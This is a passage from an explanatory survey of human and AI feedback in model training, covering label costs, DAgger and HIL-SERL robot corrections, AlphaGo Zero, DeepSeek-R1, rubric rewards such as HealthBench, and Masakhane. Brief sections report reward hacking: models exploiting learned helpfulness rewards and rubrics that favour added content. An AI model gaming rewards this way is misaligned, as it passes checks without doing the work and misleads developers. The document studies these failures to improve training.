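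Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Skywork estimated that each of its human labels cost 10 to 70 cents, though some of the paper's authors worked on them unpaid.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Noise averages out as labels accumulate, but bias does not. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as a difference between the probability that a person prefers an answer and the probability that the AI judge does.

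A small calculation shows what this means for a budget. Suppose a share p of people prefer short answers to a certain kind of question, and a developer estimates p from n human labels. The average squared error of the estimate is p(1 − p) / n. If an AI judge's preference differs from people's by b, its squared error never falls below b², however many labels it produces. The human labels are therefore at least as accurate once

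n ≥ p(1 − p) / b².

If p = 0.6 and an AI judge picks the short answer 70% of the time, the bias b is 0.1, and 24 human labels are as good as an unlimited number of AI labels. If b is 0.02, it takes 600 human labels to do as well. A reward model has to learn about thousands of kinds of questions, so 600 human labels for each would soon become unaffordable, and a slightly biased judge may be the better choice.

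The calculation treats people's preferences as the right answer. Human labels can also be biased when the goal is correct answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved most of the wrong answers that the trained reading models gave. Human labels also take on an AI judge's bias if annotators paste in its answers or anchor on its suggestions.

Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first and expects large projects to add human data eventually. In some later work, people label the difficult comparisons and a model labels the rest, which saves money if the developer can tell which ones are difficult. Companies still buy human preference data and often regard it as a competitive advantage. Lambert suggests that the data may give them finer control over how their products behave, but notes that nobody has studied this. Their spending is weak evidence of the data's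 value, since they rarely publish a comparison with cheaper AI feedback.

Developers might also need fewer comparisons. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 models answered each question, a reward model picked two answers that probably differed greatly in quality, and a judge compared them. Models trained on the resulting data performed as well as models trained with existing methods on up to six times as many labelled examples. The judge in these experiments was an LLM. Human labels cost at least a hundred times as much, so the same reduction would save far more money with human judges. People might agree more readily on pairs with an obvious winner, but their labels for those pairs might add little to what an LLM could provide for less than a cent.

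## Correcting a robot while it learns

A robot's mistakes change what it faces next, whereas a model that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next one it sees. If a robot grips a memory card at a slight angle, it then has to insert a tilted card, and a careful demonstrator may never have shown it how.

In imitation learning, a person performs a task, often by remote control, and a model learns to predict the person's action from the robot's camera images and joint positions. A weakness of this method is that the resulting policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation, has learned only from situations the person got into.

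### How errors accumulate

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much worse a policy can do than the expert it imitates. If a task has T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert would reach, its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. This is because the chance of making a mistake at some point is roughly Tε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps.

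If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping at each step and gets every step wrong after its first slip, it makes about 4.9 mistakes on average in a 100-step task (the sum of 1 − 0.999ᵗ over the 100 steps). If it recovers immediately after each slip, it makes 0.1 on average (100 × 0.001). Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the first figure almost fourfold, to about 19, but only doubles the second.

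DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. It collects the expert's advice in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached.
3. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
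4. They repeat the second and third steps, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with the task. ε is the error rate in the situations that the policies reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small and the limit grows in proportion to T. In the 100-step example, if ε is still 0.001 and u is 3, uTε is 0.3, whereas T²ε is 10. This advantage disappears when the expert cannot undo a mistake, such as dropping a glass, because u can then be as large as T.

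The guarantee also assumes that a single policy can imitate the expert well in all these situations. The proof requires a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally don't have, so for modern robots it helps explain why the method works but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Recording more laps by a human expert did not reduce the imitator's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the imitator stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program served as the expert, the imitator kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words, where the model's earlier output affected only a small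 part of what it saw next. It raised the share of letters read correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### Takeovers and rewards in HIL-SERL

DAgger requires an expert to specify the right action while the policy stays in control. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant, a person instead watches the robot, takes over when it does badly, and corrects it by doing the task. The policy still learns by imitation, so it copies clumsy corrections along with good ones.

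*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. For each task, an operator first moves the robot by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The researchers use these examples to train a detector that recognises a finished task from camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

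Next the robot practises. It earns a reward of 1 when the detector reports success and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements. The operator takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot is stuck or heading for a position it cannot get out of. A second network learns Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves each estimate towards

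r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the policy would choose there. In this way, the value of success spreads backwards to the actions that led to it. Because γ is slightly below 1, quick success is worth more. If γ were 0.99, success after 50 steps would be worth 0.61 and success after 100 steps 0.37, so the policy has a reason to become faster than its teacher.

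The system keeps demonstrations in one store and the robot's practice in another, and draws equally from both for each training batch. Actions from human takeovers go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice store. A few minutes of human control can therefore strongly influence training.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of the 12 separately trained tasks. A perfect score in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 97%. The table shows nine of these tasks. In all but the last two rows, the baseline is HG-DAgger with the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of takeovers. Takeovers were impractical for the last two tasks, so the baseline imitated 50 and 200 demonstrations instead.

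| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Baseline success | Seconds per attempt, baseline → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 → 4.8 |
| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 6.7 → 3.3 |
| Clip a USB cable in place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 7.2 → 4.2 |
| Fit the top panel of an IKEA shelf | 1 hour | 35% | 8.9 → 2.4 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 → 8.8 |
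| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 16.1 → 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt onto pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 → 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | not reported |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 3.9 → 3.8 |

These comparisons show what reinforcement learning added to the takeovers. Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of the takeovers themselves by removing them on three tasks and supplying 200 demonstrations instead.

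| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the memory card and the dashboard, takeovers achieved what roughly ten times the usual number of demonstrations could not. Takeovers alone were not enough either, since HG-DAgger reached only 29% and 41% on these tasks. The flipping result provides little evidence about takeovers, because Luo and colleagues considered them difficult and undesirable for that task. Reinforcement learning can do without human examples where practice is easy to get, as in board games, but a robot that almost never completes a task by chance has hardly any rewards to learn from.

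Other kinds of guidance may be as effective as takeovers. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) reports a system that matched HIL-SERL using a single demonstration and succeeded every time on insertion tasks.

### Correcting larger robot models

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. Many robots now start instead from a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are already trained on many tasks and robots, but usually need further training for a particular job.

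In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with extra demonstrations on a two-armed robot whose hands each have 20 joints. They trained a model on 200 demonstrations per task, then added either more demonstrations or two rounds of 50 corrections. For the same number of recorded attempts, corrections led to higher success rates than extra demonstrations on all four tasks where a person could take over from the robot. On the hardest of these, passing a marker from one hand to the other, the success rate rose from 10% to 65% after the first round of corrections and to 70% after the second.

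Each policy had 20 test attempts, so the jump to 65% is 11 more successes, but the step to 70% is only one. The researchers estimated that 100 demonstrations took 2.0 hours of an operator's time and 100 corrections took 3.9, so the 100 corrections took as long as about 195 demonstrations. Comparing equal numbers of attempts therefore understates the work that corrections required.

Corrections also had diminishing returns. Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate on the marker task from 70% to 100% with 150 practice attempts, at 1.2 hours of operator time per 100 attempts. Spending the same total time on demonstrations and corrections alone would have reached only about 75%. But reinforcement learning helped little when the starting policy succeeded less than about 20% of the time, so here the corrections made the robot good enough to learn by itself.

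*RaC* (2025) gives stronger evidence that demonstrations stop helping. It reports that robots stay far from perfect on long tasks and tasks with soft objects even after thousands of demonstrations. Its operators recorded how to back out of a failing attempt as well as how to complete the task. On hanging shirts, sealing containers, packing takeout boxes and a simulated assembly task, this approach beat the previous best method with a tenth of the data and collection time.

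How a system uses corrections can matter more than how many it gets. *OopsieRecover* (2026) turns each correction into a small program that steers the model's later attempts, instead of using it as another example to imitate. On a task with a coffee mug, this method reached 84% success with eight corrections, while fine-tuning the same model in the style of HG-DAgger reached 28% with three times as many corrections.

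The company Physical Intelligence used corrections on longer jobs. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, using demonstrations, its own practice and takeovers. For boxes, each of two rounds included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but reached about twice the starting level after the second. These figures do not separate the effect of takeovers from that of practice.

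The laundry results show that practice alone can be enough once a robot is fairly competent. Without takeovers, two rounds of practice on T-shirts and shorts raised the number folded per hour by 50%. In another test without takeovers, the robot learned to stop folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues conclude that takeovers help with large mistakes and finding new solutions, but do little for subtler qualities such as speed.

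### Late, early and clumsy takeovers

An operator who reacts late records how to recover from a failure but not how to avoid it. Zhu and colleagues therefore stored the last five seconds of the robot's movements, so that when an attempt was going wrong, the operator could return the robot to a moment before the failure and start the correction there. This works only if the objects can be returned to their earlier positions too. In one task, the robot had to turn a marker between its fingers, and rewinding the fingers could not move the marker back. For that task, the researchers went straight from demonstrations to reinforcement learning, which raised the success rate from 50% to 100%.

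An expert can also take over too early. In a simulated drawer-opening task, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) had an expert take over at one of six fixed moments, then trained copies of the same policy on equal amounts of expert data. The success rate was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert waited until step 80, probably because a takeover at the very start is little more than an ordinary demonstration.

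People also differ in how long they wait before intervening. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced operators, often because the robot had stalled or come close to an obstacle. Experienced operators gave it more time to recover on its own. If the drawer result holds for other tasks, novices' corrections may teach a robot less, although neither study tested this.

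Switching control from the robot to an operator can spoil the data. If the operator's hand is open while the robot's is closed around a marker, the robot's fingers may jump at the switch, and the recording begins with the operator adjusting their grip. A policy trained on that recording could learn the adjustment as part of the recovery. Zhu and colleagues showed operators both hand positions before the switch and blended the commands over two seconds.

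Even without such jumps, corrections are often poor. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, but their action had a higher estimated long-term value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Amin and colleagues marked every correction as a good action during training, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well. The *Q-OIL* result suggests this assumption is risky with less expert operators. *ROVE* (2026) instead treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality.

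### Who watches the robot

Somebody has to watch the robot even when it needs no help. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) note that every hour of real-robot data requires hardware, an operator and a scene reset. They list collecting data on failures and recoveries as one of the field's open problems.

People should need to intervene less as the robot improves. In *ARMADA* (2025), the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of training, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier system. *ARMADA* started with more intervention, partly because it rewound the robot before each correction, so it had more room to improve.

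*UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second model to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as a backup. This could free operators to supervise several robots, but the model may miss things that only a person nearby can judge. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment on how close a robot should come to people. People's feedback reflected their sense of safety better when they chose when to give it than when the system asked for it. The experiment collected ratings of the robot's behaviour, not takeovers.

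### Policies that depend on rescue

Suppose a robot can't free a jammed memory card, so the operator always steps in and finishes the job. Every jam in the training data is then followed by success, and the robot may learn to treat jamming as a step towards the reward. Luo and colleagues warn that repeated long interventions ending in success inflate the value estimates, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. They found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

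RLIF, an earlier method that *UniIntervene++* describes, gives the robot a negative reward whenever an operator takes over. This discourages the robot from entering situations that need rescue, and the operator's corrections don't have to be nearly optimal. But the robot's goal then depends partly on when the operator takes over, so a nervous novice could penalise actions that would have worked.

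Human takeovers can also make a weak policy look better than it is. Luo and colleagues note that HG-DAgger's success rate during training probably overstated what the policy could do alone, because many attempts succeeded only after a takeover. A falling rate of takeovers is better evidence of progress, though it could mean that the operator has become more tolerant or less attentive. The safest check is to test the finished policy without human intervention, as *ReF-HIL* (2026) did when comparing versions of its system on five tasks with a real robot arm.

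## Training without human examples in AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. A computer can play millions of games against itself and use the rules to work out who won each one, whereas robots practise slowly and can drop things. The first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against themselves. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

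### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which started with random weights. Given a position, the network assigns each move a probability and estimates who will win. The program then runs 1,600 simulations to look ahead, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that led to good positions in earlier simulations. Early in a game, the program picks each move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations spent on it. Later, it plays the move with the most simulations.

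After each game, training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, v is the network's forecast of z, π is the share of simulations that the search spent on each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move. (The full formula also has a small term that discourages extreme settings.) Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds it promising and spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 50%. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets to learn from.

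AlphaGo Zero's quality control also worked without human involvement. A new network generated training games only if it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. An equally strong network would pass this test by chance about 2% of the time.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

### Did the human games do harm?

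To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server used by amateurs. It correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. The player built on it was also stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Predicting human moves and winning are different goals, since a network that predicts people perfectly also predicts their mistakes. (The paper's text credits the human-trained network with better forecasts of who won the professional games, too, but one of its tables gives that network the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.)

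This is good evidence that imitation is a poor substitute for practice. It is weaker evidence that human games harm a program that also practises, because the human-trained network never played against itself. AlphaGo Master started from human games and then played against itself, using the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not prevent superhuman play. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11, but Master's handcrafted descriptions of the board or the quick simulated games it used to judge positions could also have held it back.

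Changes to the network's design make it even harder to attribute the 100–0 result to training without human games. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same data, a newer type of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, and merging two networks into one added about another 600. A player with a 1,200-point lead would win about 99.9% of games, so the two design changes alone could have produced a near-perfect score if their gains carried over fully to the older program. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, still consider the new learning method the most important change.

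AlphaGo Zero relied on some human knowledge, despite the title of its paper, "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge". Silver and colleagues list the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. People also designed the network and chose winning as the objective. Few tasks outside games have rules that determine whether an attempt succeeded.

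### Rewarding correct answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem when the right answer is known, much as it can score a game of Go. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They skipped the usual first step of fine-tuning the model on worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

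DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model trained only to predict text. The model was instructed to write out its reasoning before its answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. For programming problems, the answer had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but no reward depended on how it reasoned.

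For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all follow the format, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then has an A of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an A of about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its A is 3.87, so a rare correct answer has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

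DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but was then trained more conventionally, scored 39.2%. That comparison is only suggestive, because V3's training had other aims. Unlike Silver and colleagues, who trained a matching model on human games, Guo and colleagues did not train one on human solutions, so their suspicion about human reasoning remains largely untested.

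Automatic checking matters because training produces so many answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. At one minute per answer, one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 44 years to grade them.

As training went on, the solutions grew longer and the model rechecked its work more often. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But the base model had already learned from web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics, code and written reasoning. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this earlier training gave the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Without them, nearly every group of 16 solutions would have been entirely wrong.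 R1-Zero therefore did without human examples only in the last stage of its training, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random moves.

### What DeepSeek-R1 added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single solution. The model was also poor at writing and at following instructions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

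1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a more natural style. An LLM used these as examples for rewriting others, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand such solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and reasoning that kept to one language.
3. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model again, this time on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were correct solutions generated by the second-stage model, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
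4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The table compares R1-Zero with the model after each stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
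| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek started the first stage from the base model, not R1-Zero, so the low mathematics scores after that stage don't mean that the rewritten solutions damaged R1-Zero. Training on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. R1-Zero had produced the reasoning in them, so the annotators contributed style and checking more than mathematics. The same examples put the model 25 points ahead of R1-Zero on IF-Eval.

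The final model produced more readable output and was far more versatile, but it scored nine points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad. Guo and colleagues tested the reward for keeping to one language on a smaller model and found that it slightly lowered coding performance, but they kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning.

The largest gain on AlpacaEval, from 62.1 to 87.6, came in the last stage, which added preference training. However, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, judged the 66,000 pairs of answers behind the helpfulness reward. Another LLM judged the test, so some of the gain may reflect biases the two models share. Human votes offer some independent support, since R1 shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking a week after its release.

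### Problems, answer keys and faulty checks

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends less on large-scale human annotation than on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. People still had to write most of the training problems and establish their answers. These problems included 26,000 in mathematics from exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, 17,000 from programming contests and 8,000 programming tasks from real bug reports.

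Writing tests for code can take as much care as writing the problems. The original tests for 7,655 contest problems used in preparing R1's examples were not public, so DeepSeek had a model write new ones. DeepSeek then ran existing contest submissions against the new tests, discarding tests that gave wrong results for correct programs and keeping those that caught faulty ones.

A faulty check does more damage in training than in a benchmark, where it only distorts a score. Suppose the answer key for a problem is wrong, and 4 of the model's 16 answers match it while the other 12 are right. By the same calculation as before, the four wrong answers get 1.73 each and the right ones get −0.58, so training makes the mistake more likely. If all 16 answers had been right, they would all have scored 0 and the faulty key would have done no harm. A faulty key is therefore most harmful on problems where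 the model already makes the same mistake.

Incomplete tests have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues, for example, rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. R1-Zero's reward depended only on the final answer, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question received the same reward as an answer reached by sound reasoning.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found them too easy to exploit. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contest problems got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

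Guo and colleagues also left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. Proof assistants such as Lean remove much of that difficulty. They check every step of a proof when the theorem and proof are written in a formal language, and the result can serve as a reward of 1 or 0. AI systems now produce research-level proofs that computers have checked in this way. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. If a theorem about all numbers that meet certain conditions accidentally includes a condition that no number meets, the theorem is trivially true, and a model would earn full reward for a proof that shows nothing about any number.

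### Criteria written by doctors

No proof assistant can check medical advice, which often has no single correct answer. Experts can write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each question, and an LLM can check which criteria an answer meets. The best-known collection of such rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

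*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of a rubric for grading answers to a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it doesn't recommend professional help for symptoms such as weakness or numbness. The score is the answer's total points divided by the sum of the positive points. If these were the only criteria, an answer with good posture advice but no warning and no mention of calls would score (9 − 5) / 15, or 27%. Adding the warning would raise it to 60%. The other 40% depends on suggesting phone calls, which another doctor might consider unimportant.

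Rubrics began as a way to test models, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that HealthBench revealed unreliable answers in emergencies even as average scores rose. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubrics also make good training rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria for scoring.

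| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| An LLM's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| An LLM's rating, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by an LLM without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by an LLM from reference answers | 35.9% |

The model scored 10.9 points higher with the physicians' criteria than with a plain rating. Criteria written by an LLM that could consult reference answers worked about as well. The 1.1-point difference may be chance, since another table in the paper gives 37.2% for what appears to be the same LLM-written setup. Without reference answers, the LLM's criteria did somewhat worse, which Gunjal and colleagues take as evidence that expert guidance matters. If so, experts don't have to write the criteria, because their knowledge can also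 enter through the answers. Imitating expert answers directly gave the lowest score in the table, so how the training used expert work also mattered.

However, the test favours training on criteria. Its questions were new, but its criteria came from the same project as the physicians' training criteria, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) also splits HealthBench into 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing. On separate multiple-choice science questions, Gunjal and colleagues still found that training with criteria beat training with plain ratings, by up to 7% in relative terms. An LLM had written those criteria, so the result supports using rubrics but is not evidence about the value of physicians' input.

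Experts may be most useful for anticipating a model's mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about mistakes to avoid from a set written by an LLM, the score did not change. They suggest that predicting a model's common or dangerous mistakes often takes human intuition and medical knowledge.

Faulty wording is another possible reason. Their scoring formula gives credit for every criterion an answer meets, so a criterion about a mistake has to describe avoiding it. But one of their published examples describes the mistake of failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. A judge that applied this criterion literally would reward an answer for leaving out a safety warning. HealthBench avoids this problem by giving negative points to criteria that describe mistakes.

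A rubric that mostly rewards adding content encourages a model to keep adding more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2% of the custom criteria rewarded the presence of something and 8.6% rewarded its absence, compared with 76.1% and 22.5% in HealthBench. The paper found the same patterns of reward exploitation with both sets of criteria, but they were weaker on HealthBench, which is consistent with its more balanced criteria.

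A model's mistakes also change during training, so criteria can go out of date. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises criteria during training, and it changed 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria at least once. The resulting model scored 13.02 on the hardest HealthBench questions. A model trained on the final criteria from the start scored only 9.04, so most of the benefit seems to have come from changing the criteria as the model changed. Collecting new human comparisons during RLHF should help for a similar reason, but having physicians revise criteria throughout training would take far more of their time than writing them once.

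## Communities that run their own language technology projects

In some language technology projects, the people who supply the data also decide what to build and who may use it. By contrast, the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria decided what a good medical answer should contain, but only after OpenAI had decided to build the test.

### What participants can decide

Birhane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation by purpose. When the purpose is to improve an algorithm, people label, enter or clean data. Developers define these tasks, and participants may not know what the finished system is for. Labelling tweets for the security filter was this kind of participation.

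When participation is meant to improve a process, people influence the design through surveys, focus groups or trials. Birhane and colleagues put human-in-the-loop model development in this category, along with crowdsourcing and co-design. Participants can change a product and sometimes its goals, but the organisation sets the limits, and whether the product should exist is not open to discussion.

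In collective exploration, a community organises a project around its own needs and can abandon it. Collective exploration takes a lot of time and money, and Birhane and colleagues say it is rare in AI.

The kinds of participation overlap because one activity can serve several purposes. Reading sentences aloud for a speech recogniser improves an algorithm, but it is also part of collective exploration if the speakers' community chose to build the recogniser. Crowdsourcing is classed as the second kind, but ImageNet's crowd workers only checked pictures, which fits the first.

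Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969) ranks participation by how much power people gain. Arnstein warned that without a transfer of power, those in charge can claim to have considered everyone while only some people benefit. A single ladder is hard to apply when people control one decision but not another. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) instead ask why people participate, which decisions are open to them, who takes part and how. For each question, the answer can range from consulting people to letting them own the project. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consulted people about details and left the main decisions to the developers.

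### Masakhane's translation models

Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school, as an online research community for translating African languages, according to *Masakhane* (2020). These languages had little digital text. In May 2020, for example, Wikipedia had about six million articles in English and none in Luo, which has 4.2 million speakers.

Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) report in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* that the Masakhane community grew to more than 400 people from at least 20 countries within a year. Members needed no qualifications and had no fixed roles. Someone who wanted teaching material in their own language could learn to train a translation model from the community's tutorials and then help decide which texts to collect. Members also voted on meeting agendas.

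They also chose the languages. Thirty-three members contributed 46 benchmarks, each consisting of a published model and its test score. These covered translation from English into 39 African languages, from French into two more, and from three languages into English. Some members also collected new text. A Nigerian team translated its own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped the community get access to parliamentary translations.

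Most of the models were trained and tested on JW300, an existing collection of translated texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. To find out how well the models handled other subjects, 11 volunteers corrected translations of a COVID-19 survey and of TED talks, evaluating 707 translations in ten days.

The table gives BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a reference translation. For the survey and the talks, the reference was the volunteer's correction of the model's own translation.

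| From English into | Training sentences | Religious text | COVID-19 survey | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | not tested |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | not tested |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | not tested | 7.9 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 and 26.6 (two volunteers) | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
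| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | not tested |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | not tested | 60.5 |

Scores on the religious text made several models seem much better than they were. The Dendi model scored 22.3 BLEU on it, but its survey translations needed more than one correction per word. The Luo and Igbo models had almost the same score on religious text, yet the Igbo model did far better on the talks. Volunteers who correct a machine translation usually keep some of its wording, which raises BLEU, so the low scores are especially strong evidence of poor translation.

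Igbo scored 11.9 on the survey and Yoruba scored 85.9, although they had almost equal amounts of training text. Nekoto and colleagues explain that Igbo has many dialects and that the model mixed them, while the volunteer had to settle on one. A lenient Yoruba volunteer could also have contributed to the gap, since the survey had only 39 sentences. The two Hausa volunteers gave almost the same overall score but agreed only moderately about which sentences were good (rank correlation 0.56).

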